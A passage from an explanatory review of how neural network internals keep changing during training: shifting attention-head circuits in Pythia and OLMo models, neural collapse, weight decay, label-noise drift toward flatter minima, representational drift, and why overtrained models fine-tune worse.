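The final circuit can be very small. Yao and colleagues assembled one from L13H7 and 18 neurons, with a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Ten of the neurons are at the subject's position and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular ones. The other eight are at the verb's position, where three support the right verb and five work against it. L13H7 outputs a list of 256 numbers at each position, but a single direction in that output carries nearly all of the information about whether the subject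 is singular or plural.

They chose the 18 neurons partly by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete. For instance, L15H2 still carries some of the signal. The small circuit also works less well when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Its sufficiency then falls to 42%, although the full model still gives the right verb a clearly higher probability than the wrong one.

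### Ten runs of a smaller model

A result from one model could be due to chance, so Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of pythia-410m with different random seeds. Median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end of training. The median agreement gap barely changed, from 3.35 to 3.39.

| Seed | Neurons at step 2,000 | At step 50,000 | At the end | Leading head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
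| 0 | 766 | 14 | 12 | same |
| 1 | 462 | 12 | 6 | same |
| 5 | 477 | 58 | 29 | same |
| 7 | 473 | 16 | 14 | same |
| 6 | 569 | 9 | 8 | changed |
| 8 | 467 | 15 | 14 | changed |
| 2 | 345 | 23 | 48 | changed |
| 9 | 472 | 36 | 58 | changed |
| 3 | 491 | 12 | 30 | changed |
| 4 | 446 | 35 | 255 | changed |

All ten runs needed fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, but in four of them the number rose again after step 50,000. The most important attention head had changed by the end in six runs. Even in the other four, the set of three most important heads changed. The new top head was sometimes in an earlier layer and sometimes in a later one, so the shift doesn't seem to follow a consistent direction.

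Of the four circuits that grew, those in seeds 2 and 9 kept nearly all of their old neurons and added others. In seeds 3 and 4, the model replaced all or nearly all of the old neurons. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's group at step 50,000 was in its final group of 30, and only one of the 35 in seed 4's group was in its final group of 255.

Seeds 3 and 4 were also the two runs whose training loss spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and their neuron counts jumped at the same points. After its spike, seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, then relearned it. Seed 3's agreement didn't suffer, even though the model came to rely on an entirely different group of subject neurons. Someone watching only its agreement score would have missed the change, although the loss spike would have been a clue.

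### Heads that leave a circuit and heads that only seem to

The same question arises for induction heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for these heads in three models that use about a billion weights for each token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE has about 7 billion weights in total but, as a *mixture of experts*, sends each token through only some of them. The paper is a single-author preprint, with only one training run of each model.

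Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens in which a pair A, B was followed later by another A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position. Xu then measured the overlap between the first heads to pass this test and those that passed it at the end, dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. In Pythia, five heads passed early on and three at the end, with two in common, for an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap was 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

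Models with similar overlap can have changed in different ways. OLMo lost no induction heads, and its overlap is low because two heads joined the one it started with. In Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads stopped behaving like induction heads. One head in OLMoE at first attended to B 156 times as strongly as to a typical position, but later attended to it no more than to any other.

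A head can lose the attention pattern without leaving the circuit. Xu tested for this by disabling the heads that had lost the pattern and comparing the damage with that from disabling random heads in the same layers. In Pythia, disabling the three fading heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points early in training but made practically no difference at the end. By then, these heads had become *attention sinks*, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

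Two of OLMoE's strongest early heads became *duplicate-token heads*, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Disabling one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Disabling a third head, which had been a duplicate-token head throughout and had never passed the induction test, lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is a step in induction, so a head's label can change while the head remains part of the circuit. The ablations show that these heads help with the task, but not exactly what they contribute.

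Xu describes the models' ability to do induction as stable, but the accuracy figures seem to conflict with this. Disabling three heads early in training lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, so the model must have scored at least 10.2% at the time. By the end of training, accuracy on this test was about 4–5%, a fall of at least half. The test uses random tokens, which are very different from ordinary text, and the models may have become no worse at induction on real sentences. Still, these results are better evidence that heads change roles than that they do so while accuracy stays flat.

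### Circuits that grow

In a larger model, the number of heads involved in a skill grew. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as the capital of Canada in *Time Course MechInterp*. They worked backwards from each predicted token and kept only the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. Between the first checkpoint they examined and the final model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of all 1,024.

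Most of the early heads were general ones that contributed to tokens throughout the sentence. Their number rose from 94 to 233, while the number of heads that contributed only to particular answers rose from 11 to 99. The answer-specific group was the least stable. Of the heads that were in it at the last intermediate checkpoint (step 200,000) or in the final model, only a fifth were in it at both points, but more than two-thirds of the model's training, which ran for about 652,000 steps, came between them.

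The growth also overlaps with learning. The first checkpoint was at step 5,000, but the model didn't reach 80% accuracy on facts about places until step 25,000, or on facts about people until step 70,000. The model may have needed some of the new heads to learn the facts.

Hakimi and colleagues found that the neuron layers were much steadier than the heads, but they warn that their method may exaggerate the difference. They treated each layer's thousands of neurons as one component and used a stricter threshold for these layers than for heads. Their analysis would probably have missed a few dozen neurons taking over a function from others in the same layer, as the agreement neurons did in seed 3.

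The growth in OLMo-7B is compatible with the shrinking circuits for agreement because the two studies counted different things. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons that produce half of a measured effect, and a small group can produce that half while many other components make minor contributions. Hakimi and colleagues counted every head above a fixed threshold, on many different facts, without disabling any of them.

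### Can the weights show which parts matter?

A general measurement of the weights would be an easier way to track a circuit than repeated interventions, if it worked. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on pythia-1b with strings of nested brackets, where the model has to choose the right closing bracket. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 components (heads and whole layers of neurons). Eight of the 26 track which brackets are open. Removing that information from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size made little difference.

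They then estimated the local learning coefficient (how tightly the data constrain the weights) separately for each component. In the final model, removing components with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.64), but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16. They found that the usual estimator's random walk shifted weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they restricted their own samples to weights that left the predictions almost unchanged.

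Ji and colleagues followed the model through all 154 checkpoints using a related quantity, the *Fisher trace*, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small random changes in a component's weights. When a component's Fisher trace changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change in the same direction, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's Fisher trace with the typical removal effect across the whole model, so most of the match reflects a trend that all the components share. A measure like this could show that a model is changing, but it would do little to help researchers detect that L13H7 was taking over from L15H7.

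The model's accuracy on brackets rose gradually over training and ended at only 59.5%, so this also isn't an example of a model changing internally while its accuracy stays flat.

### Did the algorithm move or change?

During the handover in pythia-1b, the model may have kept its algorithm and moved it to other parts of the network, or it may have switched to a different algorithm that gives mostly the same answers.

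The answer depends partly on how finely we describe the algorithm. If we describe it as detecting the subject's number, carrying it to the verb's position and raising the score of the matching verb, then pythia-1b used the same algorithm at the beginning and the end. This description fits the fact that the subject neurons stayed while the head changed, and it fits the stable steps that Tigges and colleagues found in a different task.

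The later circuit differs in at least two ways. At step 2,000, both of the main heads took the number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end of training, L13H7 also took it from the preposition ("near" in "the guard near the doctors"), so the number must first have been copied there. This route was about half as strong as the direct one.

The other difference is in how the head's output reaches the verbs' scores. In Pythia models, the heads and neurons of a layer work in parallel, so neurons can't use the output of heads in their own layer. L15H7 and L15H2 are in the last layer, so their output went directly into the verbs' scores. L13H7 is two layers earlier, so neurons in the remaining layers can process its output before the model picks a verb. Eight of the 18 neurons in the final circuit do this. Yao and colleagues' estimates of neuron influence are consistent with this.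 At step 2,000, the strongest neuron at the verb's position had about a fifth as much influence as the strongest one at the subject's position, but by the end it had 1.7 times as much.

The model probably kept the same overall method but changed how it carried it out. Whether that counts as a new algorithm matters less than whether the two circuits respond differently to unusual sentences, and the existing experiments don't settle that. Accuracy fell on sentences with a misleading noun, possibly because L13H7 is more sensitive to such nouns than the early heads were, but much else in the model changed over the same 141,000 steps.

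Checkpoints from the middle of the handover would allow a fairer comparison. At step 18,000, L13H7 and L15H7 both carried a substantial part of the signal, so researchers could disable each in turn and see which sentences the model gets wrong. Similar errors would suggest that both heads run the same algorithm. If the model mostly failed on sentences with misleading nouns when one head was disabled, and on sentences with adverbs when the other was, the heads would be doing different things. Repeating the adverb test at step 2,000 would also help show whether the early circuit had the same weakness as the final one.

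Tigges and colleagues' method can also detect a change of algorithm, because the known steps should explain less of the effect if a model starts to do something else. For agreement, the method would be convincing only if the steps explained much more than half of the effect and were described in enough detail to include the stop at the preposition.

### Studying a single checkpoint

Most circuit analyses examine one checkpoint, usually the last. In pythia-1b, L15H7 was the main head for agreement at step 5,000, with a score of 51%, but its score was only 4% in the final model. The earlier result would therefore be a poor guide to which head to remove to disable agreement in the final model.

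Findings about what a circuit does seem to stay true longer than findings about which components do it. The three steps for choosing "Mary" over "John" stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, although that is one task in one family of models. The specific heads differ even between runs of the same model. In the ten pythia-410m runs, the leading heads ended up in layers ranging from 16 to 23. An analysis that names particular heads should therefore say which checkpoint and run it describes, and anyone applying it to a later checkpoint needs to repeat the interventions there.

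Researchers can miss a head's role if they only check whether it still has the same attention pattern. OLMoE's duplicate-token heads still mattered for induction after they had lost theirs. Removing heads one at a time can also mislead, because another head may compensate. In the bracket task, removing all eight heads in pythia-1b's first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each one separately. While one head is taking over a job from another, both are doing it and each may look less important than it is, so researchers should also remove them together.

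## Why does a network keep changing when its loss has stopped falling?

Suppose a network sits exactly at a minimum of its loss, training uses no weight decay, and every step uses the whole training set. The gradient is then zero, and ordinary gradient descent leaves every weight where it is. Real training rarely meets these conditions. A loss that looks flat is usually still above its minimum, most recipes include weight decay, and each step uses a small random batch of examples, whose gradient differs from the average over all of them. Any of these can keep the weights moving. (So can optimisers whose steps have a fixed length even near a loss floor, as *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) explains.)

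### The loss can still fall after every answer is correct

Cross-entropy loss reaches exactly zero only at an infinite margin. With two possible answers and a margin of *m*, the loss is log(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ), which is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Both look like zero on an ordinary plot. The push towards a larger margin is 1/(1 + *e*ᵐ), which shrinks with the loss but never reaches zero. If the margin grows at a rate proportional to this push, each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

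In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho give the best-known account of what happens inside a network during this slow stretch. They trained three standard types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets and kept going long after training accuracy had reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. They then looked at the last hidden layer, where each image produces a list of numbers, called its *features*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions.

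As training went on, the points for images of the same class drew together around the class's average. The class averages also spread out evenly, approaching equal distances from their common centre and equal angles between every pair, measured from that centre. The averages of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues call this process *neural collapse*.

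The angle follows from the number of classes, *C*. Suppose *C* arrows of length 1 add up to zero, as arrows from a common centre must, and every pair has the same cosine *c*. The squared length of their sum is then

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. The output layer approached the same shape, with each class's output weights pointing toward that class's average features. In the end, the network nearly always picked the class whose average features were closest to the input's.

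The collapse may happen because training keeps increasing the margins. The examples with the smallest margins contribute most to the loss, so training can reduce it by pulling outlying images towards their class and moving the classes apart. But these networks were also trained with weight decay, and the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) dropped tenfold twice during training, so the experiments don't show how much of the collapse comes from margins alone.

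Only the training accuracy was flat. The training loss kept falling towards zero. Test accuracy changed by a median of 0.35 percentage points between when the networks had fitted their training data and the end of training. It rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.0 points, and fell in the other three, by up to 2.7 points.

#### Does the collapse happen elsewhere?

Later tests suggest neural collapse is less general than this. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports measurements of a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT-Base, a language model, on two text-classification datasets. The spread within each class shrank during the first few passes through the data, then stayed about the same, and didn't approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

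The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) describes each class by a "connectome", a map of connections between units, which is an idea borrowed from brain imaging. Late in training, while the features were collapsing, these maps became more variable within each class, and their class averages moved apart without staying equally spaced.

An image classifier can treat all cats alike, but a language model's next word depends on context. If the model had the same internal activity in every context that calls for a verb, it couldn't choose between "eat" and "sleep". *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves, for the case of two options, that the features must keep a minimum amount of spread if the choice depends on context.

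Abrahao then measured 14 language models. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variation in the features was between contexts that lead to the same next token, and 4–12% was between broad categories of token. In Pythia models, the share between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by mid-training and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout, so these changes didn't happen at a flat loss.

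Abrahao also found a flaw in a common test for neural collapse, in which an average cosine of −1/(*C* − 1) between class averages is taken as evidence that they are evenly spaced. When the *C* class averages are measured from their common centre and are all the same distance from it, their average cosine has this value however they are arranged. This objection doesn't undermine Papyan and colleagues' result, because they also measured how much the cosine varied from pair to pair.

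### Weight decay shrinks what the loss doesn't depend on

Weight decay shrinks every weight at every step, while the gradient acts only on weights that affect the loss. A weight that affects the loss settles where the gradient balances the decay, but an unneeded weight keeps shrinking. If weight decay removes 0.01% of a weight per step, an unneeded weight halves in about 6,900 steps without changing the loss.

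Weight decay can also reorganise the weights that remain. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) analyses two-layer ReLU networks that start with large weights. These networks first fit the data quickly, while the direction of each hidden unit (the pattern of input it responds to most) hardly changes. The units then shrink, and finally many of them turn to point the same way, so a wide layer acts like a much narrower one.

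The units keep turning because weight decay leaves the network slightly short of a perfect fit. The small remaining error produces a gradient that turns the units towards a limited number of directions. Units also align without weight decay in networks that start with small weights, so alignment alone doesn't show that weight decay caused it.

This mechanism fits grokking, where the sum of the squared weights falls as the network drops what it memorised. It doesn't explain every simplification, because heads in the small list-sorting networks still partly specialised without weight decay. All of this evidence comes from small networks. The most direct test for networks used in practice would be to train the same model with and without weight decay from the point where its loss levels off, and compare the internal changes.

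### Noise can move weights towards flatter solutions

A large network usually has many weight settings that fit its training data equally well. Plain gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches, but if the gradient is noisy, the weights can keep moving among these settings.

The theory is clearest for *label noise*, where the training program adds a fresh random number to the target answer at every step. A simple example is the loss (*uv* − 1)², used earlier to illustrate a redundant weight. The network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights, *u* and *v*, and should output 1. The loss is zero wherever *uv* = 1, including at (4, 0.25) and (1, 1).

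Suppose the noisy target is 1 + ε and the learning rate is η. One step of gradient descent then gives

$$u' = u + cv, \qquad v' = v + cu, \qquad c = 2\eta\,(1 + \varepsilon - uv).$$

Squaring and subtracting gives

$$u'^2 - v'^2 = (1 - c^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

Since *c*² is positive whether the noise is positive or negative, every disturbance makes the two weights slightly closer in size. The loss keeps *uv* close to 1, so a network that starts at (4, 0.25) moves along the curve *uv* = 1 towards (1, 1). Without noise, *c* is zero everywhere on the curve, so the weights don't move.

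The slide is so slow that, with a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of ±0.1, the difference *u*² − *v*² takes roughly 150,000 steps to halve. The noise also keeps the weights slightly off the curve, so the loss against the true target averages about 0.002 near (4, 0.25) and 0.0002 near (1, 1). On most plots, this loss would look like a flat line at zero.

The move does show in the total curvature of the loss, which is the *trace* of the Hessian (the sum of the entries on its diagonal). On the curve *uv* = 1, the trace is

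$$2u^2 + 2v^2,$$

which falls from 32.1 at (4, 0.25) to 4 at (1, 1). The local learning coefficient (LLC), by contrast, is 1/2 at both points, since it doesn't depend on how steep the valley is.

Testing the network's answers wouldn't reveal the move either, since the network computes the same function at both points. A researcher who measured the curvature still couldn't tell that noise was responsible, because weight decay would also move the network towards equal weights. The trace is exactly twice the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces.

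#### From two weights to a network

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a more general version for networks trained on squared error. For a network with output *h*(*x*, θ) on input *x* and weights θ, they defined

$$\mathrm{reg}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\big\rVert^2.$$

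This measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. For the two-weight network it is *u*² + *v*², which is 16.1 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1). Blanc and colleagues showed that training with label noise is drawn to a solution with zero training error only if no nearby zero-error solution has a lower value of this measure.

In their experiments, the network's function changed too. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, it settled on a curve of length 5.2. With label noise, it first fitted the points almost as closely, then moved to a simpler curve of length 4.3 over a much longer time.

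In another experiment, a network had to recover a 100 × 100 table of numbers from 2,500 measurements, which is possible because the table had a simple hidden structure. Training error fell quickly to near zero with or without noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without noise, but with noise it kept falling to zero after training error was already near zero.

That theorem describes which solutions attract the weights nearby, and the analysis guaranteed only a very small movement. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that training can travel much further. If a network starts close to zero loss, label noise brings it near a point where the gradient of

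$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},$$

is small, even relative to λ. *L* is the training loss, σ the size of the label noise and *B* the number of examples per step. At small learning rates, the penalty *R* is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian, the same quantity that falls in the two-weight example. Higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen the penalty. Higher learning rates also make it fall more heavily on the directions of greatest curvature.

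#### Does ordinary training have this kind of noise?

People rarely add noise to labels on purpose, so the result matters in practice mainly if choosing examples at random has a similar effect. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compared how several kinds of noise affect a network that has reached zero loss. With a learning rate of α and noise of size σ, dropout (switching off random units during training) moves the weights over about 1/(ασ²) steps, and label noise does so over about 1/(α²σ²). For α = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 steps for dropout and a million for label noise. Choosing batches at random, with no other noise, produced no movement on either time scale.

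A network with zero loss fits every example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero, so a batch's gradient is zero whichever examples it contains.

A language model can't predict every token with certainty, because the same few words can continue in many ways, so the gradients of individual examples never all reach zero. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise amounts to training on data where each input appears with two conflicting answers. They suggest that data that are hard to fit could have a similar effect, but leave this for future work. The movement towards flatter solutions is well established for label noise in simplified settings, but its role in training a language model is still a guess.

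### Noise can also cause drift with no direction

In the two-weight example, some zero-loss solutions are flatter than others. If all the solutions are equally flat, noise does not push the weights toward any particular one, and they can wander.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyzes this in a linear network trained to reproduce its own input. The first layer, *U*, turns an input *x* into hidden activity *Ux*, and the second layer, *W*, turns that into the output *WUx*. If the first layer rotates the hidden activity and the second layer undoes the rotation, the output stays the same. The sum of the squared weights and the curvature of the loss also stay the same, so neither weight decay nor the loss favors one rotation over another.

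The effect of noise can be split into two parts. *Fluctuation* moves the weights away from the set of best solutions. This raises the loss, and the gradient pulls the weights back, so they stay within a limited distance of the set. *Diffusion* moves the weights along the set, where nothing pulls them back. These small random movements add up, and the hidden activity for a given input gradually rotates away from where it was, although the output stays accurate.

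The two parts are linked, because the gradient has no component along the set while the weights are exactly on it. Only after a fluctuation has moved them off can the next example push them sideways. As a result, diffusion is slow and very sensitive to the training settings. When the inputs are purely random, its rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{16}\,\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma}\,(n-1)(n+2),$$

where η is the learning rate, γ the strength of weight decay and *n* the number of input values. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. Without weight decay (γ = 0) there is no drift, since the network can then copy every input perfectly and the examples' gradients vanish, as in Shalova and colleagues' analysis of random batches.

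The network's representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. If one input makes up half of the training examples, its representation drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others, according to the formula for large networks. Simulations closely matched the theory.

#### The parallel with brains

Neuroscientists had already found something similar in animals, which they call *representational drift*. Over days or weeks, different neurons come to respond to the same thing, while the animal's performance stays stable. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov modelled their network on the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells. In 2021, Schoonover and colleagues had reported that the responses to a given odour in this region gradually changed, although the animals could still identify it, and that responses to familiar odours changed more slowly.

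The model reproduces both findings, so noise from the order of the examples could cause such drift. This doesn't show that such noise causes drift in the brain, since other models produce drift from random changes in the connections between neurons.

Larger networks also show signs of rotation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes fitted to a model's internal activity fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. Rotating the activity back recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering the other half required changes that a rotation can't make, so rotation explains only part of what happened, and the model may also have been learning something new in those steps.

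### Late changes may stay within narrow limits

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found that two image classifiers moved less freely late in training than they could have if nothing had held their weights back. The classifiers were VGG-16 and ResNet-20, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

Zhou and colleagues tracked the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, a table of how much a small training step on one training image would change the network's output on another, for every pair of images. Two networks with similar tables would respond similarly to further training. They measured the distance between tables from two moments of training as 1 minus the cosine between them. This distance is 0 if the tables are identical up to scale.

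The table changed a great deal early in training. Later, its distance from its state at step 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 rose for a while and then levelled off. The table kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of directions, which the researchers call the *cone effect*.

The changes inside the cone were still useful. Zhou and colleagues switched from normal training to a simplified version that holds the table fixed, and the later they switched, the better the final test accuracy tended to be. This means the networks were still improving, so the experiment isn't a clean test of what happens once performance has levelled off.

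The cone effect is evidence against unlimited change in how a network learns, but it doesn't contradict the drift Pashakhanloo and Koulakov describe. Rotating the hidden activity in their network leaves the kernel unchanged, so the hidden layer could drift indefinitely without affecting the kernel. Researchers therefore have to track the units or weights, rather than the kernel, to find out whether drift has limits.

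### Drift inside a practical language model

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) studies OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on code, at 35 checkpoints from its main training run. It covers 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". For each element, Wilam compared the model's neurons when the word was used as code and when it appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment. The 7,373 neurons (5%) with the strongest difference are the element's *carriers*.

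For 16 of the elements, the grammar fixes or narrows down what comes next, as with the colon after "for x in y". Wilam measured the loss at these positions in 24 series. Between 84 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training, the loss was flat in 20 series and rose in four. A series still counted as flat if its loss fell by up to 10% of the remaining drop, or by up to one unit of measurement noise. The model's loss on its training text as a whole was still falling.

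The group of carriers kept changing for all 169 elements. Near the end of training, about 46% of an element's carriers dropped out of the group within 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Two sets of test prompts disagreed on about 16% of the carriers even at the same checkpoint, which leaves about 30 percentage points of real change. The early carriers also lost their importance. When Wilam took the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens and removed them at the end of training, the damage was statistically indistinguishable from that of removing random neurons, while removing the current carriers did clearly more damage.

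#### Which causes fit?

An element's frequency had almost no relation to how many of its carriers stayed (median correlation −0.07), and the carriers changed more and more slowly even though the learning rate was constant. Both results contradict free diffusion, which predicts that frequent elements drift more slowly and that drift keeps a steady speed at a constant learning rate.

The weights also moved less far than they would have in a random walk, where steps are independent and distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. In the one layer that Wilam checked, the weights covered about 65% of that distance over 20,000–30,000 steps early in training and only 30% late. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as they would if the weights were moving within a shrinking region.

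Of the neurons that dropped out of an element's group, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had been outside the group at the same time. The model seems to have a lasting pool of suitable neurons and to use different ones at different times. Wilam favors the explanation that noise moves the weights among equivalent ways of doing the same job, within limits that tighten during training. Wilam arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, and it doesn't explain what sets the limits or why they tighten.

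The evidence on weight decay is inconclusive. OpenCoder's developers didn't publish their weight decay setting, and the weights in the layer that Wilam checked grew by 81–89% over the period. Weight decay wasn't shrinking that layer overall, but it could still have removed unneeded parts.

Larger margins also remain possible, since the loss at positions where the grammar allows only one token was about 0.09 and could still fall. In a branch of training where the learning rate gradually fell, seven of 23 series dropped clearly below their earlier floor. But the mix of training data changed at the same time, so the lower learning rate may not be the reason.

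A language model also changes because, unlike the small networks, it is always learning something else. Neurons that help with "for" loops may start to help with other text as the model improves on the rest of its training data. Wilam found only weak support for this: elements lost slightly more carriers when the groups for other elements grew more (correlation 0.09). New learning is hard to separate from noise in a single run, so Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. If noise drives the drift, the carriers should settle sooner with the falling rate.

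## Do hidden changes affect what the model does later?

Two networks that compute the same function give the same answer to every input, so a difference between them can matter only if someone changes their weights or uses their hidden activity for something new. For example, the two-weight network from the label-noise example outputs the correct value, 1, with weights (4, 0.25) or (1, 1). The loss is zero in both cases, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight raises the average loss to about 0.16 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

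Checkpoints that match only in average loss can differ more, because they can also give different answers to unusual inputs. For example, the regression model got worse on large inputs while it was becoming simpler.

### Equal loss, unequal performance on a new task

Two real language models with exactly the same loss are hard to find, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on real text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) got around this by generating artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. One dataset came from a random grammar, another from a *hidden Markov model* (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each), and a third from an existing language model called OPT.

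Researchers trained networks with 2 million to 730 million weights to fill in missing words. Then they froze most of the networks and trained a linear classifier on their hidden activity to answer a new question, such as which grammatical category is at a certain place in the sentence's structure.

After the loss had converged near its minimum, further training still raised accuracy on the new questions by 1.6% on the grammar data and 4.0% on the hidden Markov data. Larger networks were also more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9% on the grammar data and 2.0% on the OPT data.

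The researchers also trained a network to do badly on new tasks while keeping its original loss low. The table compares it with a normally trained network of the same size, 235 million weights.

| Source of the hidden activity | Loss | New task A | New task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful goal | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

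The last row shows a hypothetical network whose hidden activity is the correct probabilities for every word. It has the best possible loss, yet the linear classifier performed worst on its hidden activity. The normal network's hidden layer evidently held the grammatical information in a more usable form than the perfect predictions did.

#### Flatness goes along with the difference

Liu and colleagues measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, the same total curvature that fell in the two-weight example. After the loss converged, the trace kept falling as accuracy on the new tasks rose. On a third grammar task, the network with the harmful goal scored 50.2% and had a trace of 19.3, while the normal network scored 55.7% and had a trace of 8.0.

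They also explain why training would make a language model flatter. Random batches produce no such movement in a network that fits every example exactly, but a language model never fits them all exactly. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. The best model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but every "tea" in the data still pushes the score of "tea" up by 0.3, and every "coffee" pushes it down by 0.7. These pushes average to zero, but their variance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This equals the curvature of the loss with respect to that score, 0.7 × 0.3.

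This equality holds in general for a model that predicts the true probabilities. The noise is therefore strongest in the steepest directions, and Liu and colleagues prove that it moves the weights along the set of best solutions towards a lower trace. This goes further than the work of Blanc and colleagues, who had only suggested that hard-to-fit data could act like label noise. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with a tiny learning rate, starting from a perfect solution, but the experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately.

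These results don't show that flatness caused the better performance. The harmful goal directly targeted performance on new tasks, so the sharper surface may be a side effect. The researchers prove a link in one small case, a one-layer transformer that fills in missing brackets. Of the many solutions that predict the missing bracket perfectly, the flattest counts opening and closing brackets, which is what the new task requires. Others combine many random features whose effects mostly cancel, and that cancellation raises the trace.

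### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning worse

Developers rarely use a language model straight after *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text. They first *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. They generally expect a better pretrained model to give a better fine-tuned one.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a dataset of conversations. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this decline after longer pretraining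 *catastrophic overtraining*.

The pretrained model was still improving on every task tested, so its curve wasn't flat. This is arguably worse for monitoring than a flat curve, because improving scores are reassuring.

The effect doesn't always appear. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining didn't hurt it on that task, though it did worse on some others. They also saw no catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may avoid the effect, or it may appear only after more tokens.

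#### Growing fragility

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the trained weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. This damage grew steadily with longer pretraining. At first, the model improved by more than the damage grew, so longer pretraining still gave a better model after the noise was added. Beyond a certain length, the damage grew by more than the model improved, so longer pretraining gave a worse one. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

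Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint, as a developer normally would, removed some of the problem. Even with the best rate for the new task, very long pretraining worsened results on that task for two of six datasets and worsened prediction of ordinary text for four of six.

A linear network shows how learning more can make a model fragile. It has two layers of width *d*, and it learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the feature also needs large weights, which noise can disturb. With noise of size γ, this adds 2*d*γ²σ to the loss, so the net change is

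$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

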